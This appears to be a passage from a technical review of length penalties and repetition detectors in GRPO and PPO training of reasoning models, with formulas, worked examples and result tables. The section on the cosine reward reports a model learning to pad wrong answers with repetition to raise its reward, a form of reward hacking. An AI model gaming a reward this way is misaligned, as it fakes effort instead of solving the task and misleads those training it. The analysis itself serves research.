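The last row of the table comes from a design that also penalizes wrong answers for their length. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) includes this penalty so that a model doesn't waste tokens on a problem it cannot solve, and recommends a small coefficient so that the penalty doesn't disturb the main reward too much. Under GRPO, a small coefficient doesn't give that protection when all four rollouts fail. The shortest failure gets +1.34, as if it were a success, and training makes it more likely.

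Kimi's formula reduces this effect. For the same four failures it gives 0, 0, −0.17 and −0.5, so the advantages are +0.82, +0.82, 0 and −1.63. The shortest failure no longer does better than the next shortest, but training still reinforces both. DAPO's penalty would give all four the same reward, since they are far below 16,384 tokens. The full DAPO system discards any group whose answers are all right or all wrong and samples more problems until the batch is full, which removes both cases where the coefficient cancels. In *APR*, Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) chose DAPO over GRPO for training with a length penalty, citing DAPO's theoretical advantages for this purpose.

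Li and colleagues multiply the reward by a length factor instead of adding a length penalty. The resulting reward is R / (1 + αL/L̄), where R is the original reward, L is the response's length, L̄ is the group's average length, and α sets the penalty's strength. A wrong answer with R = 0 stays at 0 whatever its length, so when every answer in a group fails, the formula doesn't favor shorter ones. It also works for non-binary rewards, because length has a larger effect as R rises.

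Multiplying changes little when every rollout is correct. With α = 1/3, the four correct answers in the example would get advantages of +1.43, +0.35, −0.53 and −1.25. GRPO's advantages always sum to zero within a group, so when all the answers are correct, any reward that ranks them by length must give some of them a negative advantage. Li and colleagues therefore calibrate α so that typical good answers keep a positive advantage, and accept that some correct answers will not.

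They also report that training with Kimi's length reward collapsed, and blame the added length term, which can raise a response's score without improving its correctness. They don't include results from that run. Moonshot trained Kimi k1.5 with the same reward but a different training algorithm, so the formula does not always cause collapse.

### The diluted baseline and the difficulty mismatch

Peng and colleagues look for the harm in groups that mix right and wrong answers. Suppose *n* of *G* rollouts are correct and the correct ones have an average length of L̄. Under the linear correct-only penalty, the advantage of a correct answer before GRPO divides by the standard deviation is:

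(1 − n/G) − γ(L − (n/G) × L̄)

The term 1 − n/G is the credit for being right where others failed. The rest compares the answer's length with a baseline. Peng and colleagues argue that the natural baseline would be L̄, the average length of correct answers, but GRPO uses (n/G) × L̄ because wrong answers score 0 and lower the group's mean. In the group with correct answers of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens and two wrong ones, L̄ is 6,000 but the baseline is 3,000, so even the shorter correct answer counts as 1,000 tokens too long. Peng and colleagues call this the dilution of the length baseline, and argue that it stops the model from distinguishing necessary from redundant reasoning.

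The formula supports only part of that argument. Dilution lowers the advantage of every correct answer in a group by the same amount, so the gap between a short and a long correct answer stays at γ times the difference in length. Dilution does reduce the credit for being correct, in the example by 0.03, compared with a credit of 0.5. The derivation also omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which restores most of the loss. If all the correct answers have the same length, their advantages are exactly what they would be with no penalty.

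A large γ does more damage. In the same group, the 8,000-token correct answer has an advantage of exactly zero at γ = 0.1 per thousand tokens. At higher values of γ, its advantage is negative, so training makes that correct answer less likely.

Peng and colleagues also argue that a fixed γ is too harsh on hard problems, where correct solutions have to be long, and too lenient on easy ones. This assumes that γL is large enough to compete with the reward for a correct answer. In the worked example, which uses a small γ under GRPO, the penalty instead puts almost no pressure on hard problems and full pressure on easy ones.

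Peng and colleagues' training runs mostly fit the worked example. They trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, on 2,470 competition problems. DeepScaleR is a version of the R1-Distill model that had already gone through reinforcement learning. The table gives accuracy and average tokens on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and on AIME 2025. The rows without a penalty use REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), an algorithm that compares each rollout with the mean of the others and does not divide by the standard deviation. DDCA is Peng and colleagues' method.

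| Model | Training | GSM8K | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | none | 81.2%, 1,683 tokens | 21.9%, 12,158 tokens |
| | RLOO, no penalty | 85.1%, 1,921 | 25.0%, 11,202 |
| | GRPO, linear penalty | 76.1%, 421 | 23.3%, 10,160 |
| | DDCA | 85.0%, 1,211 | 26.5%, 9,616 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | none | 86.9%, 1,700 | 31.1%, 8,301 |
| | RLOO, no penalty | 87.2%, 1,424 | 30.8%, 7,994 |
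| | GRPO, linear penalty | 77.2%, 224 | 27.5%, 6,437 |
| | DDCA | 86.9%, 672 | 29.8%, 6,109 |

The linear penalty reduced accuracy most on the easy problems. DeepScaleR's responses on GSM8K shrank from 1,700 tokens to 224 and its accuracy fell by almost ten points, while on AIME 2025 its accuracy fell by fewer than four. Li and colleagues' penalised models followed the same pattern, losing accuracy on MATH-500 but not on AIME 2024.

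DDCA calculates separate advantages for correctness and length. It compares the length of each correct answer only with the lengths of other correct answers, maps the result to a range from 0 to 1, and multiplies the length advantage by the share of rollouts that succeeded. Because DDCA uses RLOO, the coefficient β on the length advantage no longer cancels, so halving β halves the length advantage. For the four correct answers in the worked example, the length advantages would be about +0.39β, +0.15β, −0.15β and −0.39β.

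DDCA still measures lengths in standard deviations, so it separates two correct answers that differ by ten tokens as strongly as two that differ by 4,000. DDCA also differs from the linear-penalty run in its baseline, its scaling by difficulty and its training algorithm, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from removing the dilution.

### Length effects without a penalty

GRPO can also change response length even when the reward has no length term. All tokens in a rollout share its advantage, and the original GRPO loss averages over the tokens in each rollout before averaging over the group. Each token's weight in the update is therefore the advantage divided by the rollout's length.

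In the earlier group of 16 with 4 correct rollouts, a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. Each token gets a thousandth of that if the answer is 1,000 tokens long, but only a thirty-thousandth if it is a 30,000-token loop, so training discourages each repeated token one-thirtieth as strongly. The same division encourages each token of a correct answer more when the answer is short. Correct answers should therefore get shorter and wrong ones longer. *DAPO* describes this effect in long responses, where gibberish and repeated words were common. Averaging within each response punished them too weakly, and length and randomness grew in an unhealthy way.

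*RL in Name Only?* (2025) reaches the same result by a separate analysis, which assumes that a rollout's advantage is spread evenly over its tokens. The paper also tests a simpler, supervised form of training and finds, as the analysis predicts, that a model that learned from both correct and wrong responses wrote longer outputs than one that learned only from correct ones.

A 2025 variant called Dr. GRPO removes the division by response length and by the standard deviation. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that this reduces the bias but makes updates noisier. Removing the division by the standard deviation also keeps the penalty's effect on the advantages proportional to its coefficient, γ. With γ = 0.01, the group of four correct answers would have advantages between +0.03 and −0.03, while those in the evenly split group would be between 0.45 and 0.49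 in size.

The practical effect of the length bias is unclear. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias matters little in GRPO, because the contributions of correct and wrong rollouts roughly balance within a training step. The paper finds a stronger effect in GSPO, a related algorithm that clips updates for whole responses. Clipping in GSPO leaves correct responses dominant, and the model's output tends to get shorter.

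*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared loss functions on a 1-billion-parameter model. After 80 steps, Dr. GRPO reached accuracies of 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs, against 52.6% for the standard method. The two Dr. GRPO runs differed by 1.5 points, so their gains of 0.3 and 1.8 points over the standard method may be chance. Eighty steps may also be too few for a length bias to build up. In DAPO's ablation, weighting all tokens equally added only one point of accuracy, but the researchers kept it because response length then grew more steadily.

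Once all tokens have equal weight, whether training lengthens or shortens responses depends on which rollouts are longer. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CLIFF*, derive this from the special token that ends a response. A response of L tokens contains one end token and L − 1 tokens that each continue the text. Reinforcing a rollout therefore makes continuing more likely at L − 1 positions and stopping more likely at one. They add up these pushes over a group of N rollouts, and since the advantages sum to zero, the total is:

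lengthening pressure = Σ AᵢLᵢ = N × σ × (average correct length − average wrong length)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If 4 of 16 rollouts are correct and average 5,000 tokens, while the wrong ones average 3,000, the pressure is about +13,900 and responses tend to grow. If the two averages are swapped, the pressure is about −13,900 and responses tend to shrink. Han and colleagues conclude that GRPO amplifies any existing link between length and correctness in a model's rollouts, and that padding alone cannot raise the reward.

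The result assumes a reward of 0 or 1, the same advantage for every token in a rollout, a loss that weights all tokens equally, and rollouts that all finish. It therefore leaves out the length bias of the original loss and the effect of overlong responses, which never produce an end token and whose negative advantages act against further growth in length.

*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that wrong answers were often longer than correct ones during GRPO training of Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Under Han and colleagues' formula, a correctness reward with equal token weights should then shorten responses without any penalty. However, the Qwen3 experiment used the original GRPO loss, which may itself have helped make the wrong answers long.

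### When a penalty collapses training

In reward collapse, responses become very short and accuracy falls sharply. Several research groups have encountered it. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes GRPO-λ, a method designed to address this problem because length penalties had often caused accuracy to drop suddenly early in training.

In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) investigated which penalties cause collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on about 15,000 mathematics problems for 1,200 steps, with 16 rollouts per problem. In the main comparison, they always gave correct answers a bonus of up to 0.3 for being short and varied only β, the weight on a length term for wrong answers. The table gives results on MATH-500.

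| Weight β on wrong answers | Accuracy after 1,200 steps | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.8% | 5,553 |
| 0, one run | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| 0, another run | 59.6% | 591 |
| 0.01 | 65.8% | 901 |
| 0.05 | 61.8% | 991 |
| 0.10 | 66.2% | 1,453 |

All three runs with a length term for wrong answers collapsed, even at a weight 30 times smaller than the bonus for correct ones. Of the two runs without the term, one collapsed. Across all the designs they tried, Lee and colleagues report that all eight cases with a continuous length signal on wrong answers collapsed, as did one of the six without it.

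Their explanation has two parts. In groups with both right and wrong answers, a reward of −βL for wrong answers penalizes longer ones slightly more than shorter ones, and this small pressure adds up over thousands of updates. When every answer in a group is wrong, length alone determines the reward. They argue that as these answers become closer in length, the standard deviation of the rewards approaches zero and the advantages grow without bound, pushing the model strongly towards short answers. They prove this for groups of two and extend the argument informally to larger ones.

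The formulas imply the steady pressure in mixed groups, but not the unlimited growth. With two rollouts of different lengths, the advantages are always +1 and −1, by their own proposition. For any group size the advantages have a ceiling, which is √15, or about 3.9, for 16 rollouts, because the numerator shrinks together with the standard deviation. A difference of a few tokens between failures therefore produces advantages as large as a difference of thousands. Han and colleagues' sum even suggests that the total push towards brevity fades as lengths converge. If all tokens have equal weight, it is about −8,900 for four equally successful rollouts of 2,000 to 8,000 tokens, but about −90 for lengths of 5,000, 5,020, 5,040 and 5,060 tokens.

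The reward formulas in the paper's appendix raise a bigger difficulty for its theory, which assumes that longer failures score worse. For the runs with β above 0, the appendix gives a wrong answer a reward of −β(1 − L/Lmax), where L is the answer's length and Lmax is the maximum length. This penalty shrinks as the answer gets longer, so it favours long failures. Two published methods that also collapsed don't support the theory either. One gives every wrong answer −1, whatever its length, and the other gives −1 divided by the length, which again favours long failures. Of the collapsed designs in the appendix that have a term for wrong answers, only a uniform penalty of 0.3 × L/Lmax on all responses makes long failures score worse. Unless the formulas are misprinted, pressure to fail briefly cannot explain most of these collapses.

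All the collapsed designs reward brevity in correct answers. That pressure would be strong here, because the model was already good at such problems. If it solves a problem 95% of the time, 44% of its groups of 16 will be entirely correct, and in those groups GRPO applies the brevity reward at full strength however small its coefficient. Groups containing only failures are rarer. Lee and colleagues calculate that they make up 2.8% of groups even on problems the model solves only 20% of the time. They accept that rewarding brevity in correct answers can cause collapse, since it happened in one of their runs with β = 0, but they treat it as a secondary cause.

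All-correct groups may not explain all of the instability, because training stayed stable with the paper's own remedy, ACOER. It too rewards brevity only in correct answers, and its adjustable coefficient also cancels in all-correct groups. But the coefficient starts at 0.02 instead of 0.3 and falls when accuracy drops, which weakens the pressure in mixed groups. ACOER also measures length against a budget that follows the recent average. Some of the differences may be due to chance, since the experiments used one small model and one or two runs per setting.

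Penalties with a fixed threshold did not collapse in these experiments. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the flat parts of the reward, where a small change in length changes nothing. But GRPO never calculates the slope of the reward, and a group with rollouts on both sides of a threshold still gets full-sized advantages. Once every rollout is below the threshold, length stops affecting the reward and the pressure to shorten ends, whereas a linear penalty keeps applying that pressure at every length. DAPO's soft penalty also applies to wrong answers, but it too stops applying pressure once every rollout is below 16,384 tokens.

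Collapse can take a long time to appear. With the uniform penalty on all responses, the model's average length on MATH-500 had fallen from 5,553 tokens to 3,279 by step 400, with accuracy at 86.8%, so the penalty would have looked successful if the trial had ended there. By step 1,200, average length had fallen to 561 tokens and accuracy to 68.0%.

ACOER ended with 88.4% accuracy, close to the original, and cut response length by 62% to 2,134 tokens. The loss was concentrated in the hardest fifth of the difficulty scale, where accuracy dropped from 78.4% to 74.6%. GRPO with a correctness reward and no length term also shortened responses, to 4,091 tokens after 1,000 steps, and kept accuracy at 88.8%.

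## Repetition detectors in the reward: formulas, and training runs with and without them

Unlike a length penalty, a repetition detector measures repeated text directly, so in principle the reward can penalize loops without penalizing long reasoning. In practice, the effect depends heavily on what the detector counts, how large the penalty for each repeat is, and which tokens receive it. Training runs that differed in these choices had opposite results.

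### What detectors count

Most detectors count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. The simplest measure is the share of n-grams that are not new:

repetition = 1 − (distinct n-grams / all n-grams)

Another measure, coverage, is the share of tokens that lie in any n-gram occurring more than once. The two can give very different scores to the same text. Take a correct line of algebra:

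> 2x + 3 = 11, so 2x + 3 − 3 = 11 − 3

If every number, letter, word and symbol is one token, the line has 18 tokens and 16 3-grams. Three of the 3-grams repeat earlier ones, so the repetition score is 3/16, or 0.19. But 13 of the 18 tokens belong to a 3-gram that occurs twice, so coverage is 0.72. Short n-grams flag a lot of ordinary mathematics, but with 5-grams both measures would be zero for this line, because no run of five tokens occurs twice.

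A periodic-tail detector checks only the end of the text. It compares the latest tokens with those a fixed distance earlier, tries a range of distances, and reports a loop if the text matches over several periods. Lazaridis and colleagues used a criterion of this kind, three exact repeats of 5 to 40 tokens at the end. The detector ignores an expression that recurs at scattered points in a solution. It also misses a loop that the model has already left, unless the check runs during generation. The range of distances also matters. *Uncovering Uncontrolled Repetition through Residual Stream Dynamics* (2026) notes that comparing only adjacent tokens can miss a cycle, since one repeated unit may consist of several tokens.

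Exact matching also misses repetition in which a few words change. *Nougat* (2023), which predates reasoning models, describes a model that converts pages of academic papers into text. The model got stuck repeating itself on 1.5% of test pages, sometimes alternating between two sentences with slight changes in wording. Its developers instead built their detector on the model's raw scores for its most likely tokens.

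*MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company MiniMax, applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning. Complex prompts sometimes led to extremely long, repetitive rollouts, which produced large updates that risked destabilising training. The researchers found string matching ineffective because the patterns varied too much. Like Duan and colleagues, they observed that the model assigns near-certain probabilities to tokens inside a loop, so they stop a rollout once 3,000 consecutive tokens have each had a probability above 0.99.

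This is a strict condition. If every token had a probability of exactly 0.99 and the model sampled at temperature 1, its chance of choosing the expected token 3,000 times in a row would be about one in 12 trillion. At 0.9999 the chance would be 74%. The rule therefore stops only loops that the model has almost no chance of leaving. It could raise a false alarm when a model copies a very long passage or writes out hundreds of zeros, but ordinary reasoning contains far too many uncertain words to trigger it. The rule should also catch loops like the numbered list of constellations in which every entry was Volans. A comparison of long strings misses that loop because the numbers keep changing, but the numbers are easy to predict. The rule would miss a semantic loop, since a single less certain word resets the count.

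MiniMax's researchers wanted to end loops early rather than penalise text that was already repetitive. One reason to prefer this is that a basic policy-gradient update changes a chosen token's score in proportion to the advantage multiplied by 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. For the same advantage, the score of a token with a probability of 0.999 changes 1/500 as much as that of a token with a probability of 0.5. Penalising the fortieth copy of a sentence therefore changes little per token, and a penalty has most of its effect where the loop began and other continuations were still likely.

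The large updates that MiniMax saw may come from the number of tokens in looping responses. Its loss weights all tokens equally, so in a group of 16 responses, one 40,000-token loop would supply 35% of the tokens if the other fifteen had 5,000 each. *MiniMax-M1* credits the stop rule with preventing instability and speeding up generation, but gives no figures. The rule may also act as a mild penalty. If a stopped rollout stays in the batch, a reward that checks answers will count it as a failure because it has no answer.

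### The 5-gram penalty in Phi-4-reasoning-plus

Microsoft used an explicit repetition penalty to train Phi-4-reasoning-plus, one of the nine models whose loops Pipis and colleagues measured. Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report*, define the penalty as the larger of two terms:

- the number of 5-grams that occur more than five times, divided by the number of all 5-grams
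- the highest count reached by any such 5-gram, divided by one fifth of the number of words

The total reward combines the penalty with an accuracy score:

reward = 8/13 × accuracy score − 1/13 × repetition penalty

A correct answer has an accuracy score of 1 up to 25,600 tokens. The score then falls, reaching 0.5 at the maximum length of 31,744. A wrong answer scores close to −1 if it is very short and −0.5 from 3,702 tokens on. The highest possible reward is 8/13, or about 0.62.

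Suppose a 1,000-word response ends with a ten-word sentence repeated 40 times, and its first 600 words contain no repetition. The response has 996 5-grams, and 396 of them start inside the loop. These 396 consist of ten different 5-grams, each occurring 39 or 40 times. The first term includes every occurrence, so it is 396/996, or 0.40. The second is 40/200, or 0.20. The penalty is the larger one, 0.40, which its weight reduces to 0.03, about a twentieth of the maximum reward.

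The notation in the technical report doesn't specify the counting rule. "The number of 5-grams that occur more than five times" could also mean the ten distinct 5-grams. The first term would then be 0.02 or less, the second term would determine the penalty, and the deduction would be 0.015.

The second term also makes the penalty harsher on very short loops. If a repeated phrase of *p* words fills a share *s* of a long response, the first term is about *s* when every occurrence counts, and the second is about 5*s*/*p*, which is larger for phrases of fewer than five words. A response that repeated one word throughout would have a penalty of about 5 and lose 0.38.

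If the model restates the same idea 40 times in different words, the deduction is zero as long as no run of five words occurs more than five times. Because the formula misses this semantic loop, which wastes as many tokens as the verbatim one, some developers have turned to judges that compare meanings.

The repetition term's weight of 1/13 is small, but under GRPO its effect depends on the other responses in the group, as with length penalties. Phi-4-reasoning-plus trained on groups of eight. If four answers are correct and four are wrong but long, deducting 0.03 from one correct answer for repetition gives it an advantage of 0.95, compared with 1.02 for the other correct answers. If all eight are correct and shorter than 25,600 tokens, their accuracy scores are identical, so only the repetition term separates them. If one response then contains a loop, its advantage is −2.65 and the others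 get +0.38.

The same happens if the only repetition in the group is harmless. A 5,000-word solution that uses one five-word expression six times loses less than 0.001. In an otherwise identical group of correct, unpenalized answers, its advantage would still be −2.65. This can happen in mathematics, as the false alarms from Pipis and colleagues' looser criterion showed.

The extra round of reinforcement learning raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 63.1% to 78.0%, and responses became about 1.5 times as long on average across the reasoning benchmarks. Abdin and colleagues trained for 90 steps and chose the checkpoint with the best score on AIME 2024. Because these gains come from the whole training round, they can't be credited to the repetition term. The round didn't noticeably change the loop rate that Pipis and colleagues measured, though 90 steps with a small weight on the repetition term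 may have been too little to change it.

### A reward that paid for padding

Later work built on the repetition penalty that Yeo and colleagues published in February 2025, as part of their experiments with long chains of thought. They credit Moonshot AI and others with earlier use of length and repetition penalties to stabilise training. Their own penalty corrected a reward that had encouraged repetition.

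To keep reasoning from growing until it hit the length limit, they made the reward depend on length through a cosine curve:

reward = r_L + ½ (r_0 − r_L) × (1 + cos(πL / Lmax))

Here L is the length of the response, Lmax is the limit, r_0 is the reward at length zero and r_L is the reward near the limit. The formula in the paper's appendix swaps r_0 and r_L, which contradicts the paper's definitions. As the response got longer, the reward fell from 2 to 1 for correct answers and rose from −10 to 0 for wrong ones. A response that reached the limit without finishing received −10.

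The idea was that a model should be brief when it can solve a problem and think longer when it can't. The numbers show how strong the second incentive was. The limit was 14,336 tokens:

- a wrong answer of 3,000 tokens scores about −9.0
- a wrong answer of 12,000 tokens scores about −0.6
- a correct answer of 12,000 tokens scores about 1.1

Adding 9,000 tokens to a wrong answer raises the reward by 8.3 points, while making that long answer correct adds only another 1.7. The reward did not depend on the content of the added tokens, and repeating old text is much easier than finding a new approach to a hard problem.

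Yeo and colleagues describe the effect on when a model stops as a kind of trained risk aversion. With the rewards above, a model that stops at 3,000 tokens has a positive expected reward only if its answer has at least an 83% chance of being right. At 12,000 tokens, a 38% chance is enough. When the model's answer is probably wrong, continuing to write therefore raises its expected reward even if the extra text does nothing to improve the answer.

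The cosine reward made length and training accuracy more stable, but after enough training the model began to fill its answers to hard questions with repetition instead of learning to solve them. The word "alternatively", which the researchers used as a rough sign of trying another approach, became rarer. The incentive to add length was strongest when training accuracy was low, because more of the rollouts were wrong and could gain from being longer.

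This padding differs from loops that run to the token limit because the model could gain reward from it only by stopping in time. A response that never finished got −10. The reward at least partly caused the padding, whereas the loops in Pipis and colleagues' experiments came from steps that a model had failed to learn. If a penalty reduces padding, that is therefore only weak evidence that it would prevent those loops.

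### Putting the penalty on the repeated tokens

The remedy was an n-gram penalty with n = 40. The program records every run of 40 tokens in the response. When a run repeats an earlier one, each token in the repeat receives −0.05, while the first copy is not penalized. A twelve-token sentence can appear four times in a row without a penalty, because no run of 40 tokens recurs until the fifth copy.

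Yeo and colleagues could apply the deduction to particular tokens because they trained with PPO, which can give each token its own reward. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so a loop at the end would also lower the advantage of useful early steps. For each token, PPO adds up the rewards that follow, multiplying a reward *k* tokens ahead by γᵏ, where γ is a discount factor that reduces later rewards. The researchers changed this calculation to allow separate discount factors for the correctness reward and the repetition penalty.

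In the 1,000-word example, treating each word as a token, the penalty would mark 390 tokens and total −19.5, far more than the difference of 12 between the best and worst cosine rewards. Without discounting (γ = 1), every token in the first 600 words would carry the full −19.5, even if the reasoning there was sound. With γ = 0.99, the penalty falls mainly on the loop and the text just before it, where the model could still have continued differently. The discounted penalty is about −4.9 just before the first marked token and only about −0.03 for a token 500 positions earlier.

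The correctness reward needs a higher discount factor than the repetition penalty, because an early step may make a correct answer possible thousands of tokens later. When Yeo and colleagues lowered both discount factors to 0.99, accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 47.9%, below the 50.4% the model scored before reinforcement learning. The model quickly abandoned approaches and jumped to new ones.

To test the penalty itself, they trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the cosine reward, once with the penalty and once without. The run with the penalty scored higher on the benchmarks and produced shorter chains of thought. This is the most direct evidence that a repetition penalty can help, though it comes from one pair of runs on one model, with a reward that encouraged repetition.

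A separate comparison kept the correctness discount at 1 and varied only the discount on the repetition penalty. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500, AIME 2024, TheoremQA (800 questions that apply theorems from mathematics, science and finance) and a 1,000-question sample of MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions.

| Discount on the repetition penalty | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro |
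|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 50.4% | 3.5% | 20.6% | 32.4% |
| 1 | 55.7% | 5.0% | 25.7% | 34.5% |
| 0.999 | 58.0% | 4.6% | 26.0% | 36.5% |
| 0.99 | 57.8% | 3.8% | 24.5% | 33.3% |

Yeo and colleagues conclude that a lower discount factor enforces the penalty more effectively, but the accuracy figures only partly support this. A factor of 0.999 did best on three of the four benchmarks. A factor of 0.99, which keeps the penalty closest to the repeat, beat no discounting only on MATH-500 and was slightly worse on the other three. The penalty may work better when it also affects tokens somewhat further from the repeat. The differences are small enough that another set of training runs might change the ranking.

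### HAPO's 3-gram penalty

A test from Cornell University had the opposite result. In *HAPO*, Huang, Zhang and Cardie (2025) trained R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B to reason briefly by recording the length of the shortest correct answer so far for each training problem. A new correct answer gains reward if it is shorter than that record and loses reward if longer. In an additional experiment, they followed Yeo and colleagues in adding a repetition penalty, which subtracted 3-gram coverage from the reward at full weight.

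Accuracy fell by about 5.5 points on GSM8K, 8 on MATH-500 and 9 on AIME 2024, and responses got shorter. The table also shows another variant from the same paper, which had no repetition penalty and compared each answer's length with the average for past correct answers instead of the minimum.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAPO | 79.1%, 661 tokens | 81.1%, 2,978 tokens | 26.6%, 8,171 tokens |
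| HAPO with 3-gram penalty | 73.6%, 404 tokens | 73.1%, 2,782 tokens | 17.7%, 6,996 tokens |
| HAPO with average length as reference | 74.5%, 413 tokens | 74.9%, 2,676 tokens | 18.3%, 7,487 tokens |

The last two rows are very similar. Huang and colleagues expected the average to shorten responses more slowly, but it was the more aggressive setting. The 3-gram penalty did almost as much damage as stronger pressure to be brief, and it may have worked in much the same way. The longer a mathematical text gets, the more likely it is that any given 3-gram has appeared before, so coverage tends to rise with length even if the model never loops. If so, the experiment added a second length penalty to a reward that already had one.

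The repetition penalty also removed HAPO's guarantee that every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one. Without the penalty, the length term can lower a correct answer's reward from 1 to no less than 0.3, and a wrong answer can never score above 0. The penalty subtracts coverage, the fraction of tokens in repeated 3-grams, which can be as high as 1 and so can reverse the order. For example, a long correct answer with a reward of 0.3 and half its tokens in repeated 3-grams ends up at −0.2, while a short wrong answer with a reward of 0 and a tenth of its tokens in repeated 3-grams ends up at −0.1.

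This matters more because HAPO sampled only two responses per problem, and with two responses GRPO keeps only the sign of the difference in reward. The wrong answer would get an advantage of +1 and the correct one −1, as if their correctness had been swapped. Nobody knows how often this happened in training, but the algebra line above shows how easily correct working reaches a high 3-gram coverage.

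Huang and colleagues suspect that the penalty was too strong, and suggest longer n-grams and a lower weight. Both changes would make reversals rarer. With a lower weight alone, the repetition term would still determine which of two correct answers scored higher whenever their length rewards were nearly equal.

### rStar2-Agent: legitimate checks that look like repeats

A detector can also do harm without changing the reward. In *rStar2-Agent*, Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model at Microsoft Research to solve mathematics problems using Python code. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. To discourage sloppy solutions, they sampled 32 rollouts per problem and used only 16 in the update. Correct rollouts were less likely to be selected if they contained failed code or formatting errors. Wrong rollouts were chosen at random so that the model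 would see many kinds of failure.

In an early experiment, they extended this filter to repetition, using the n-gram method from Phi-4-reasoning. Correct rollouts that the detector flagged were less likely to be used in training, but their reward was not reduced. Even this indirect use of the detector lowered the model's reasoning scores and had an unwelcome effect on its average response length.

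When the researchers read the flagged rollouts, they found that the detector could not reliably separate bad repetition from good reasoning. For example, a model might run nearly the same code twice with different inputs to verify a result. The two calls share most of their text, but the different inputs make the second one a useful check. The formula printed for Phi-4-reasoning requires a 5-gram to occur more than five times, so two similar calls alone would not trigger it. Either the flagged rollouts contained more shared text elsewhere or the filter used a lower threshold.

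Shang and colleagues concluded from this and other failed attempts that the reward should depend only on whether the final answer is correct. They argue that complicated rules introduce bias and punish useful behaviour that the designer did not foresee. They give no figures for the n-gram filter, and present their experience with it as a practical lesson rather than proof that such detectors can't work. Their model is also an unusual case, because code and fixed-format tool calls are far more repetitive than prose.

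### Whether to discard overlong rollouts

The same group disagrees with DAPO's developers about how to treat rollouts that hit the length limit. DAPO's developers left these rollouts out of the update to avoid punishing sound reasoning for its length, and this raised accuracy in their training.

When Shang and colleagues stopped counting overlong rollouts as failures, they saw no benefit and the share of overlong rollouts rose. Many of those rollouts contained repetitive patterns, and they suspect the model kept producing them because it received no signal to stop. They went back to counting overlong rollouts as failures. In the first stage of training, with a limit of 8,000 tokens, the share of rollouts over the limit rose above 10% several times but soon fell again.

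The two findings are compatible if overlong rollouts contained different things in the two projects, because discarding them is sensible when most are unfinished solutions but harmful when most are loops. At the start of its training, rStar2-Agent wrote only about 1,000 tokens per response, so a response that reached 8,000 was more likely to be a malfunction than a solution that needed more room. A detector could help by separating the cases, so that training penalized overlong rollouts that ended in a verbatim loop and discarded the others.

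Tan, Gao and colleagues (2025) found in early tests that about 10% of their models' responses were excessively repetitive and abnormally long. In *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization*, they gave overlong responses a reward of −1, compared with 0 for a wrong answer and 1 for a correct one before any length adjustment.

The lower score provides a training signal that a 0-or-1 reward lacks. If all eight rollouts in a group fail and one of them is overlong, the 0-or-1 reward gives every rollout 0 and the model learns nothing. Scoring the overlong rollout −1 gives it an advantage of −2.65, but it also gives the other seven an advantage of +0.38 each, so training would reinforce wrong answers merely because they ended. To prevent this, Tan and colleagues capped the advantage of wrong answers at zero. They also kept the advantage of correct answers positive, since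 their separate length penalty could otherwise push it below zero.

This approach needs no definition of repetition. It penalizes any loop that reaches the length limit, including a semantic one, but also any sound solution that doesn't fit within the limit. It has no effect on padding in responses that finish before the limit, the kind the cosine reward encouraged.

### What differs between the runs

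The table compares the four uses of an n-gram detector. The penalties are for the 1,000-word example with the 400-word loop, again treating each word as a token.

| Run | What counts as repetition | Cost of the loop | Reward for length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine reward | second copy of any 40 tokens | 19.5 in total, on the repeated tokens | longer wrong answers score higher | better scores, shorter reasoning |
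| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 5-gram that occurs more than 5 times | 0.03, on the whole response | longer wrong answers score higher, up to 3,702 tokens | effect of penalty not isolated |
| HAPO | second copy of any 3 tokens | 0.40, on the whole response | shorter correct answers score higher | 5 to 9 points lower accuracy |
| rStar2-Agent | n-gram method from Phi-4-reasoning | lower chance of selection if correct | none | lower scores |

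The size of the n-gram probably matters most. Three-token sequences recur all the time in mathematics, but a 40-token sequence seldom recurs by accident, so the penalty in the cosine-reward run could be very heavy and still leave almost all legitimate text unpenalized. The run that improved had the heaviest penalty in the table, which suggests that a strong penalty is safe only if the detector makes few mistakes.

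The placement of the penalty may also have protected useful reasoning. The cosine-reward run penalized mainly the repeated tokens, while HAPO lowered the advantage of the whole response, including any steps that led to a correct answer. However, only the discount experiment tested placement directly, and the model trained there with an undiscounted penalty still did better on all four benchmarks than before reinforcement learning.

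How the reward treated length determined how much harmful repetition there was to remove. Under the cosine reward, a model could gain more than eight points by padding a wrong answer, so a penalty on copied text had an obvious use. In Phi-4-reasoning-plus, padding stopped increasing the reward at 3,702 tokens. HAPO never rewarded extra length, and its responses were already less than half as long as the original model's on GSM8K and MATH-500. Much of the repetition left in them may have been ordinary mathematical notation that the model needed to solve the problem.

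## Trials of length penalties and token budgets: what happened to accuracy

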